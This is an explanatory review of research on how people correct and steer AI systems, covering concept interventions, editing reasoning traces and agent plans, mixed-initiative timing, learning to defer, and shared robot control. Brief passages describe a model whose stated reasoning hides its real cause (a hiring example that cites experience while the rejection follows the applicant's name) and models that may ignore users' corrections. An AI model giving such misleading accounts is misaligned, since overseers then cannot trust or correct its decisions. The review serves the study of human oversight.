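*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested real users instead of a simulated one. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten pictures of skin, each showing either a melanoma or a harmless growth. A model that was correct on 70 per cent of these pictures offered a second opinion, with a slider for each of its 22 concepts. Seven participants used the sliders and made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none.

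In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Half of them could use sliders to change its concepts, such as the total value of their cards, and 23 did. Some players had a model that often misread aces and sevens, because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design. In one group with this model, players who made changes chose the best move 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for those who made none. But players decided for themselves whether to use the sliders, and across all the groups the difference was not statistically significant.

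People's changes often made the concepts more accurate but not the models' outputs. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently than the participants did. For example, a dermatologist may correct a feature that she considers decisive but the model hardly uses.

However, many of the changes weren't attempts at correction. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the 93 changes in the skin study and 160 of the 243 in the blackjack study as adjustments, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept repeatedly. People may make adjustments to see how the model responds, so averages that include them probably understate how well deliberate corrections work. Both studies were also small, so they don't rule out a useful benefit.

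A concept correction normally applies to one case. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a memory that stores past corrections and reuses them on similar new cases. If the model again detects a spur in a similar flaw, the memory can remove it without user input. It would also remove a correctly detected spur if the image only looked similar, so a correction that applies to more cases needs more checking.

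### Editing a language model's reasoning

A reasoning trace seems easy to correct because the user can replace a wrong assumption and have the model continue from there. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges the trace as a hierarchy of topics, which users can review and change. The study's 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt faulty reasoning, and steer the model towards answers that suited them.

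A user's edit is certain to affect a model's answer only if the answer depends solely on the text being edited. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system built this way, in which a classifier labels a picture by reading only a written caption of it. On pictures from the 20 classes it most often got wrong, adding one phrase to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. The researchers took the phrase from the correct class, so the result shows that edits take effect, but not that users would know what to add.

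A language model that continues from an edited trace can still read the original question. This access works like the direct path in a bottleneck model. Lanham and colleagues found that models can reach the right answer despite mistakes inserted in the trace, so they might also ignore a user's correction.

The risk is greatest when the trace omits the real cause, as with the model that rejects a job applicant because of her name but cites her lack of experience. If the manager knows she has ten years' experience and corrects the trace, the model may still reject her because of her name and cite another reason. If it accepts her, the manager has learned that the model responds to his edit, but not that the original sentence caused the rejection. He would learn more by changing the name and running the request again.

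In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate, from a chatbot's internal activity, what it had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social class. A panel beside the conversation displayed these estimates. If a user changed one, the software altered the internal activity to match, which could change the chatbot's later replies.

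This correction acts directly on the calculation, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot describing itself accurately. It could still have unwanted effects, because the pattern for "university education" may also affect, for example, how formally the chatbot writes. In a study with 19 people, participants said they valued seeing the estimates and felt more in control, but the study didn't establish that people made better decisions with the panel.

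### Editing a plan before an agent carries it out

A good time to correct a mistake in a plan is before the plan is carried out, when the mistake has done no harm. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied plans in which a language model divides a task among several agents. To find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, for example, one agent might search for the chapter counts and another calculate the average. Their interface shows the steps as boxes, with arrows showing which results each step needs.

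A user of their prototype can describe a change in text or edit the diagram directly. Her text can concern the whole plan or only a part she has selected. Her direct edits can be small, such as deleting one step, or compound, such as merging several steps into one. If *P* is the plan and *S* the selected part, the new plan *P*′ is:

- direct editing: *P*′ = apply(*P*, edits)
- text about the whole plan: *P*′ = planner(*P*, text)
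- text about a selected part: *P*′ = planner(*S*, text) ⊕ (*P* without *S*)

The sign ⊕ means the software reattaches the rewritten part to the rest of the plan. Direct editing makes exactly the changes the user specifies, including any mistakes. If she writes about the whole plan instead, the planner may rewrite steps she never mentioned. If she selects one part, the others stay unchanged, but the rewritten part has to take in and pass on the same information as before, or it will no longer fit with the rest.

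Thirteen people from one research laboratory each worked on eight questions whose plans could contain errors. On four questions, they used a basic version that let them write text about the whole plan and make small direct edits. On the other four, they used a fuller version that also let them select a part for rewriting and make compound edits, some of which the planner could carry out for them. The success rates imply that they reached the right answer 37 times out of 52 with the basic version and 33 times out of 52 with the fuller one. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra controls helped participants answer correctly. Participants found direct editing less demanding with the fuller version, though they performed about 45 operations per task with it, compared with 30 with the basic version.

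Participants chose between the methods by weighing effort against risk. Direct editing was laborious but predictable. One participant compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin the plan. Of 178 text messages, 169 told the planner exactly what to do, and only 9 described a problem for it to solve. Sessions lasted from 70 minutes to nearly three hours, and towards the end participants checked results less carefully and began to accept answers that merely looked plausible.

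He and colleagues then tested the planner separately. They damaged correct plans in known ways, producing 1,150 faulty ones, and gave the planner an instruction to reverse each change. For mathematical problems, they also ran the repaired plans and checked how often the final answer was right. In the third method below, the planner wrote a list of edits for the software to apply.

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | List of edits |
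|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 27% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| All repairs | 84% | 54% | 55% |

The three methods did about equally well when a repair stayed inside one step, but rewriting the whole plan worked far better when the repair changed how steps fitted together. When the planner rewrote a selected part, its input normally included only that part. Giving it the full plan raised its success rate at adding a step from 13 to 38 per cent. The figures for lists of edits are too high because they exclude the 53 lists, out of 250, that contained an invalid edit. If those count as failures, the overall success rate is 44 per cent.

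Given these results, the participants' fear of whole-plan rewriting seems exaggerated. For each type of repair, rewriting the whole plan left at least 97 per cent of the other steps unchanged on average. But the instructions specified which steps to change and exactly how to repair them, and a vague complaint would leave the planner more room to alter the rest. A list of edits also has the advantage of showing the user what changed, although this is of little use if the plan then fails.

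Planners' own mistakes were harder to repair than the planted ones. He and colleagues collected 51 faulty plans from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had a stronger model act as the user. Written feedback on the whole plan led to a correct answer for about 20 of the plans, while feedback on a selected part did so for about one. These plans often had several connected faults, so a user who selects one part may leave faults in the others.

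Other systems let users intervene at different points. According to He and colleagues, Cocoa and Magentic-UI display a plan as a list in which users can add, edit or remove steps. A list is easier to read than a diagram, but it doesn't show which later steps depend on the one the user is about to delete. AGDebugger lets users send messages to agents and edit the messages agents send to one another, so they can correct a misunderstanding that only appears once work has begun, though by then some actions may be impossible to undo.

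### Turning a correction into a constraint

A correction to one output can also carry over to similar cases without retraining the model. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attune, a system for tasks in which a language model scores many records, such as patients in a simulated disaster. In one example, a model gave the highest severity score, 4, to both a girl with no pulse and a bleeding child who could make eye contact. Clinicians had given the bleeding child a 2. A user could overwrite that score, but the model might have made the same mistake with other patients, and rewriting its instructions could change scores unpredictably.

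Attune has the model compare about a quarter of all possible pairs of patients and give reasons for each judgement. It then looks for the set of scores that contradicts as few of these comparisons as possible, counting a contradicted tie twice. If a clinician drags a patient to a score of 3, the software fixes that score and recalculates the others, which may change to stay consistent with the comparisons. In the paper's demonstration, raising the score of one patient with breathing difficulties also raised the scores of two others. Users can also write a rule that fixes the score of every patient it matches.

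Chopra and colleagues used simulated user feedback to compare Attune with software that automatically improves a model's written instructions. The table gives the percentage of records each method scored correctly.

| | Attune, no feedback | Attune, with rules | Written instructions, no feedback | Written instructions, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60% | 86% | 36% | 78% |
| Essays | 18% | 58% | 12% | 41% |
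| Product searches | 56% | 62% | 54% | 56% |

Attune was more accurate than the written instructions throughout, but the rules improved it more only on essays and product searches. On patients, the rules added 26 points to Attune and 42 to the written instructions. Attune's lead there came from comparing patients with one another, before any rules were added. Individual examples also generalised less than the demonstration suggests. Giving Attune one correctly scored patient at each of the four levels raised its accuracy from 60 to 63 per cent, and about two of those three points could come from fixing those four patients' own scores.

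Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law also tried the system and on average rated their control over the scoring at 4 out of 5. They had no other system to compare it with, and the study didn't measure whether their corrections made the scores more accurate.

Attune shows users criteria and rules that it derives from the model's stated reasons. Chopra and colleagues warn that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations and that users should not treat them as the causes of the scores. The software enforces a user's correction whatever the model's real reasons were, even if the correction is mistaken. A rule based on a misleading reason therefore changes the score of every patient it matches.

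## Mixed initiative: when a system should act, ask or wait

A user's chances of correcting a system depend on which steps it takes without her. For example, she can edit an agent's plan only if the agent shows it to her and waits. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the system may take the next step, and the system has to determine when to act. Such interfaces fall between fully automatic systems, such as thermostats, and tools that act only on command, such as calculators. One example is an email program that offers to put a meeting in the calendar and withdraws the offer if the user ignores it.

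### Control and delegation

Horvitz wrote his principles in response to a dispute about how much software should do on its own. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two conference debates on the question. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. His FilmFinder showed films as dots on a chart and let users filter them with sliders. He wanted people to be able to predict what their software would do, so that they would take responsibility for the result.

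Maes replied that people had more tasks than they could attend to, and that the web was too large and disorganised to display on a chart. People would have to delegate, as she did when a mechanic repaired her car. She didn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job was done reasonably well. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, could sell a second-hand CD for its owner, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9.

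Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague photographed the debate with that camera, and almost every picture was out of focus because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use agents well, and acknowledged that the manufacturer might share the blame for giving too little feedback. A mark in the viewfinder showing the focus area might have prevented the mistake while keeping the focusing automatic.

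Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary and imagined an agent that would highlight promising films in FilmFinder. Shneiderman accepted software that adapted in the background, as long as users could still predict its behaviour. But neither offered a rule for when an agent should step in.

### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

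In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out twelve principles and illustrated them with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut worked as follows:

1. It estimated, from the text, the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something.
2. It used this probability to choose between doing nothing, asking her and going ahead.
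3. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit.

Several of the principles concern this choice. A system should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, consider what she is paying attention to, and ask only when the answer would be useful enough to justify interrupting her. Other principles limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or dismiss the service easily and refine its results, and the system should do less when it is less certain. For example, if LookOut couldn't identify a time, it displayed the relevant week. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew after a delay that depended on how likely she was to want help.

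The remaining principles are that automation should be worth having, and that the system should behave politely, remember recent interactions and keep learning. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then collected new examples by recording whether the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019) keeps much of this advice in its 18 recommendations for designers. These include timing services to the user's current task, making unwanted help easy to dismiss and mistakes easy to correct, and reducing or clarifying a service when the user's goal is uncertain. Horvitz's paper doesn't test whether LookOut saved anyone time, so its main contribution is its reasoning about when a system should act, ask or wait.

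### The threshold for acting

Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good the result is for the user, to each combination of what the system does and what she wants. Suppose LookOut is deciding whether to open a draft appointment:

| | User wants it | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | 1.0 | 0 |
| System waits | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Waiting is worth something even when she wants the appointment, because she can still create it herself. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, the expected utilities are:

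- acting: 1.0*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = *p*
- waiting: 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, so LookOut should act above 0.5 and wait below it. For any four utilities, the threshold is:

*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Here *B* is what the user gains if the system performs an action she wants (1.0 − 0.2), and *C* is what she loses if it performs one she doesn't want (0.8 − 0). Both are 0.8, which gives 0.5.

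Suppose LookOut sends the appointment to everyone invited instead of opening a draft. A mistake would embarrass the user, so its utility might be −2.4. *C* then rises to 3.2 and the threshold to 3.2 ÷ 4.0, or 0.8. Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but they can be negative because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*.

The formula also shows that making actions easy to dismiss can lower the threshold for acting. If an undo button reduced *C* to 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.2. The system could then act usefully on quite uncertain guesses, even though its predictions had not improved.

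### Adding the option to ask

Asking is usually worse than performing an action the user wants, because it delays her, but better than performing one she doesn't want. Suppose a question has a utility of 0.8 if she wants the appointment and 0.6 if she doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.2*p*. With the original utilities, the best choices are:

- wait if *p* is below 0.25
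- ask if *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75
- act if *p* is above 0.75

If a mistaken action is worth −2.4, the upper threshold rises to about 0.94 and the lower one stays at 0.25, so the system should ask in many cases where it would otherwise act.

Maes and Kozierok's mail program already had two thresholds of this kind, which its users set directly. Horvitz showed how to derive them from the benefits and harms to the user, and LookOut let people enter either utilities or thresholds. In both programs, asking helps only if the user considers the question. If she clicks "yes" out of habit, the result is the same as if the system had acted without asking, but it takes longer.

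### Learning to defer

A system may know what the user wants and still be the wrong one to do it. A radiologist wants every X-ray read correctly, but some she could read better than the program. In learning to defer, engineers train a model both to make predictions and to pass some cases to a person. The training aims to minimise their combined errors:

total errors = model's errors on cases it keeps + person's errors on cases it passes on

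Engineers can add a penalty for each case the system hands to a person, since the person's time is limited. Without this penalty, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely than the model to get it right. This differs from handing over every case in which the model has low confidence, because the person may be even less likely than the model to get those cases right.

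Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 of 100 X-rays show old scars, which confuse the model.

| Who reads the X-rays | Right on 80 ordinary X-rays | Right on 20 scarred X-rays | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Radiologist alone | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| Model reads ordinary ones, radiologist reads scarred ones | 76 | 17 | 93 |

To learn this division, the model needs examples of the radiologist's own answers. If the hospital later gives the work to a junior doctor who reads only 10 of the 20 scarred X-rays correctly, the total falls to 86, which is worse than the model alone. If engineers instead train the model on the junior doctor's answers, it will keep the scarred X-rays, and a hospital with a specialist will get 88 right instead of 93.

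A system trained on the average of several doctors could be wrong for most of them. A doctor's skill may also change once the system is in use. If she receives only the scarred X-rays, she may improve with practice, or tire sooner because she never gets an easy case. Engineers would have to keep measuring her accuracy on the cases she now receives.

### Deciding when to show a code suggestion

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied Horvitz's reasoning to GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code in grey when a programmer pauses. Horvitz was a member of the team. They measured costs in time, so a suggestion is worth showing only if the probability that the programmer accepts it is above:

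*p*\* = (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time if rejected − editing time if accepted)

Suppose checking takes 4 seconds and waiting takes 1, and the programmer would need 25 seconds to write the code herself or 5 to edit the suggestion. The threshold is then (4 + 1) ÷ (25 − 5), or 0.25.

This calculation requires estimates of how long the programmer would spend checking, writing and editing, but Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well. Their best model of checking time explained only 13 per cent of the variation, and they judged writing and editing times even harder to predict. They therefore predicted only whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid suggestions with a low probability of acceptance.

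They tested this on past records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Programmers accepted 22.5 per cent of suggestions in the test data, so hiding suggestions at random would have hidden a rejected one 77.5 per cent of the time. The last row of the table follows from the other figures.

| | Hiding fewer | Hiding more |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 25.3% | 52.9% |
| Share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | 94.7% | 91.3% |
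| Share of accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |

Hiding a quarter of the suggestions looks worthwhile, but hiding half would remove a fifth of the suggestions programmers would have accepted. The paper's estimate that hiding half would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6 per cent is too high, because it treats the lost suggestions as 4.6 per cent of accepted suggestions rather than of all suggestions. The corrected figure is 38 per cent. The test used records of people working with the ordinary version, so it doesn't show that anyone would have finished sooner.

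Using a threshold also assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that programmers accept, for example, 80 per cent of the suggestions to which it gives a probability of 0.8. Mozannar and colleagues describe their model as well calibrated, with an average error of 0.10. An error of that size matters little when the probability is far from the threshold, but it could easily reverse a decision when the probability is close to a threshold of 0.25.

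The damage depends on how bad a mistaken action is. Suppose LookOut gives a probability of 0.95 in cases where users want the appointment only 80 per cent of the time. With the original utilities, acting is still the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.80 compared with 0.76 for asking. If the utility of a mistaken action is −2.4, LookOut will still act, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.94, but the expected utility of acting falls to 0.32, less than half that of asking.

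Accurately predicting whether a programmer will accept a suggestion doesn't establish whether it will be useful. A programmer may learn something from a suggestion she rejects. She may also accept a fragment more readily than a complete solution because it contains less that could be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by using a model to select how much of a correct solution to display for 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the model selected a fragment from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it selected only the first token, which is a word or part of one. Tuning an assistant for acceptance could therefore lead it to offer programmers less help at a time.

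### The cost of an interruption

In Horvitz's account, the threshold also depends on the user's situation. He noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that waiting does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. He also found that people spent longer reading long messages before they were ready for scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when the message was longer.

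A programmer's readiness for a suggestion is harder to infer. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model that used these labels correctly predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for a model without them. Whether a suggestion is welcome may therefore depend on activity the software can't observe.

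*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that inactivity was a particularly poor guide to when a system should offer help. The study's coding assistant offered help after 30 seconds without activity, on the theory that an idle programmer is stuck or has attention to spare. Participants said they were often thinking hard at those moments and preferred to ask for help after failing to solve the problem themselves.

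Unprompted interventions worked better at natural breaks in the work. The 18 computer science students in the study received 398 of them. They engaged with 53.3 per cent, ignored or didn't notice 34.7 per cent, and found 12.1 per cent disruptive. They engaged with 73.1 per cent of interventions that came after they pasted several lines of code and 66.7 per cent of those after they ran the program. But they ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the work and asked whether the student needed anything else.

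Writing a comment in the code also led to engagement 69.2 per cent of the time, but caused many false alarms. The assistant treated comments as possible requests, while some participants wrote them as notes to themselves.

In Pu and colleagues' study, writing planned code accounted for the largest share of disruptions (32.7 per cent), but also for 38.2 per cent of all interactions, so it wasn't an unusually disruptive stage. Debugging was clearly a better time for the assistant to step in, with 26 per cent of interactions and only 7 per cent of disruptions. A programmer whose code has just failed has already stopped, and the assistant has an error message to work on.

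Small differences in delay also matter. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that developers were comfortable with suggestions that appeared within 300 to 500 milliseconds, but not with waits of more than a second. Developers also found it jarring when a large block of suggested code pushed their own code down the screen.

An assistant can adjust its timing by learning from rejections, but a rejection doesn't always mean the suggestion was bad. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites research in which developers dismissed badly timed suggestions without reading them. If the software treats these dismissals as judgements of the code, it may stop offering something the developer would have accepted a minute later. The paper's system instead uses feedback to change the delay before a suggestion appears, within fixed limits.

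### Whether unprompted help improves the work

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared three assistants that offered help unprompted with an ordinary chat assistant. Each of the 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with the ordinary assistant and 20 minutes with one of the other three.

| Unprompted assistant | Increase in tests passed | Preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
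| Suggestions only | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changed code | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The gains were statistically significant, but they may not have come from the timing. The unprompted assistants could read the student's code, whereas the ordinary one received only what the student typed or pasted into the chat. One participant called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it lacked this context. An assistant that could read the code but waited for a question might have helped just as much.

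The version with more frequent suggestions waited at least 5 seconds between them instead of 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. Students found it distracting, though they still passed more tests than with the ordinary assistant. Chen and colleagues had also removed some of the instructions that guided the suggestions, so frequency may not be the only reason students disliked this version. Students in several groups asked for a way to turn unprompted help off or choose how often it appeared, much as LookOut's users could.

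Pu and colleagues found less evidence of a practical benefit. Their participants used one assistant that only answered requests, one that also intervened unprompted, and one that intervened and used a moving cursor to show where it was working. Average completion time was about 17 minutes and did not differ significantly between the three. On a seven-point scale, participants rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that only answered requests, 4.6 for the one that intervened and 3.8 for the one with the cursor. The abstract says that showing the assistant's presence and context reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

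The visible cursor is a small example of exposed reasoning, since it showed participants which part of the code the assistant was working on. Eight of the 18 said it made them more aware of what the assistant was doing, while a few found it distracting. This awareness might help someone stop an unwanted edit, but the study didn't measure whether participants caught more mistakes.

The claim that unprompted help is more efficient rests largely on how quickly people dealt with it. Pu and colleagues' participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to interpret each response from the assistant that waited for requests, and about 19 seconds with the other two. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, 18 developers also responded faster to unprompted suggestions than to answers they had requested. But their requests were more often for information, while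 the unprompted suggestions contained more ready-to-use code, so the answers and suggestions may have needed different amounts of reading.

Faster responses could mean that the help was easier to understand, or that people checked it less. Half of Pu and colleagues' participants came to rely on the assistant to write the code and acted as reviewers. One of them described "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and some worried that they no longer understood the code well enough to maintain it.

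## Shared control of robots and vehicles

When a lane-keeping system starts to turn the wheel, the driver can't review the action first, the way a programmer can read a suggestion before accepting it. The car is already changing direction, so if she disagrees, she has to notice in time and steer against it.

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, as a driver and her car can. In traded control they take turns, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot and later takes the aircraft back. An experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s used traded control. Its operator could store a series of commands, such as unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, and leave the computer to run them. She could take over by pulling on the control handle, but by then the handle and the arm might be in different positions, so the computer needed a separate transition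 step to deal with the mismatch. When drivers and pilots take over, there can be a similar mismatch between what they think the vehicle is doing and what it is actually doing.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report is the origin of a ten-level scale that engineers still use, usually in a shortened form:

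| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
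| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale combines who acts with what the person finds out. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each part can have its own level of automation, which a single number for the whole task would hide. A collision warning gathers and analyses information but leaves the braking to the driver. With basic cruise control, the driver watches the road and picks the speed, and the car works the throttle. Both would fall roughly in the middle of the original scale, despite this difference. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose levels first by their effects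 on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the harm its mistakes could do. They also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination to do.

Another objection is that a single scale makes control look like a fixed quantity, so that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman's autofocus camera is a counterexample, because a photographer who knows where it focuses still controls the picture. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic doubt, agreeing with Kaber that models built on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems of real control rooms and similar settings.

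Researchers have also adapted such scales to software agents. But a level on these scales doesn't specify how to combine two simultaneous commands, a process engineers call arbitration.

### Linear blending

The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, write it as:

command = (1 − α)*U* + α*P*

Here *U* is the person's input, *P* is the movement that the robot's software predicts she wants, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose she pushes a joystick to move a robot's hand to the right at +1.0, while the software predicts that she wants to move it slowly to the left, at −0.2. If α is 0.25, the hand moves right at 0.70. If α is 0.75, it moves right at 0.10. If α is 5/6, the hand stops, even though she is still pushing just as hard.

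Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a person who shares control of a robot hand with software can always escape a standstill by changing her input, unless the software opposes every possible input with exactly the weight that cancels it, or takes full control and stays still. Outside these two cases she can move the hand, but the proof does not show that she can get it where she wants.

Switching control completely from one party to the other is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1, as *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out. Between those extremes, Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is:

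confidence = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*)

Here *d* is the distance to the predicted goal, and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 40 centimetres and α equals the confidence, α is 0.25 when the hand is 30 centimetres from a cup and 0.75 when it is 10 centimetres away. With the same two commands as before, the hand would slow from 0.70 to 0.10 between those two distances.

All of this depends on the software predicting the person's goal correctly. One method picks the object nearest the hand. A second uses the hand's path so far, which is usually a better clue. For each object, it calculates how much longer the path from the start through the hand's present position is than the best direct path. The probability of an object falls exponentially with the size of this detour. If the detour is 4 units for a bottle and 1 unit for a box, and the two were equally likely at first,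 the odds in favour of the box are e⁻¹ to e⁻⁴, a probability of about 95 per cent. On recordings of people controlling a robot, the second method identified the right object for more of each movement than the nearest-object rule did.

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that choosing α is usually the hard part of applying the formula, because a good value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty. *BlenDAgger* (2026) combines several signals to set α when a person intervenes in what a trained robot is doing. She gets more control if the robot's situation is unlike its training examples, if her command differs from the robot's, or if she pushes hard. The software also changes α gradually so that she can adjust. A rule based only on the distance to the goal might instead take control away from her just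 as she was trying to correct the robot.

### Two safe commands that produce a crash

Averaging the human's and the machine's inputs can fail even when both are safe. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the driver steers left (−1) while the machine steers right (+1). Either input alone would avoid the obstacle, but with equal weights they average to zero and the car hits it.

Unequal weights don't necessarily help. If the car has to steer at least 0.6 to either side to get past, it will crash at any α between 0.2 and 0.8. A gradual handover moves α through that range, so it is dangerous here, although it is comfortable on an open road.

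*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) traces the problem to linear blending's assumption that the driver's input is the only thing she could want and the machine's plan is the only thing it could do. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) says the result is "catastrophically" bad in some cases, which can be very hard to predict. Both papers propose keeping several possible futures for each party and looking for a path on which they agree. In the example, the machine could pass on the left as well as on the right, so it would drop its first choice once the driver steered left. The 2016 paper also reports a proof that its method is optimal, but such a proof holds only as far as the model describes real drivers and roads.

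### When wrong help costs more than right help saves

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two versions of blending with eight students, who moved their own bodies to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects. In the timid version, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached 100 per cent. In the aggressive version, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers set up half the tasks so that the robot at first predicted the wrong object, and made half the tasks hard by placing the target at the edge of the arm's reach.

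A task took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, a hard target added 22.9, and the aggressive version added 19.4. But the last figure is an average over all tasks, half of which began with a wrong prediction. When the prediction was right, every student was faster with the aggressive version on hard targets, and the two versions took about the same time on easy ones.

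Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. Together with the average difference of 19.4 seconds, this implies that the aggressive version lost about 48 seconds when the prediction was wrong and saved about 9 when it was right. This is the same trade-off as in Horvitz's threshold for acting, and here the prediction must be more than 84 per cent likely to be right. Eight students are too few to make these figures precise, but it makes sense that a wrong prediction loses more time than a right one saves, because a person has to stop and undo the wrong movement before starting the right one.

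Students mostly preferred whichever version was faster. Some chose the timid version on easy tasks even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising they were no longer steering. They were content because the robot was going where they wanted, and someone in that position may be slow to notice when it goes somewhere else.

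When the robot took over aggressively, the students also moved less precisely, which made their goals harder for it to predict. But when it headed for the wrong object, they quickly pushed the other way, its confidence fell, and it gave control back. They could correct it without an explanation because they could see the arm moving. One student said help is good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing".

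*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in both itself and the user, and even on who the user is.

### Helping before the goal is known

A robot that waits until it is confident gives no help at the start, when the user may have a long way to go. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead have it choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals:

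expected cost of a movement = Σ (probability of each goal × cost of that movement if it is the goal)

Suppose two cups stand ahead of the robot's hand, one to the left and one to the right, and the costs are as follows:

| Movement | Cost if she wants the left cup | Cost if she wants the right cup | Expected cost at 50% each | Expected cost if left is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
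| Left | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Right | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The robot can move forward immediately, because that helps with either cup. It turns left only when the left cup is more than 75 per cent likely. The full calculation also penalises departures from the user's command.

Two simplifications make the method fast enough to use. The software plans as if the user's goal will be certain after the next step, so it never moves the robot just to reveal that goal. It also plans as if she were about to stop giving input and leave the robot to finish. It infers her goal only from her inputs, not from the robot's own movements. Otherwise, each step the robot took towards the left cup would count as evidence that she wanted that cup.

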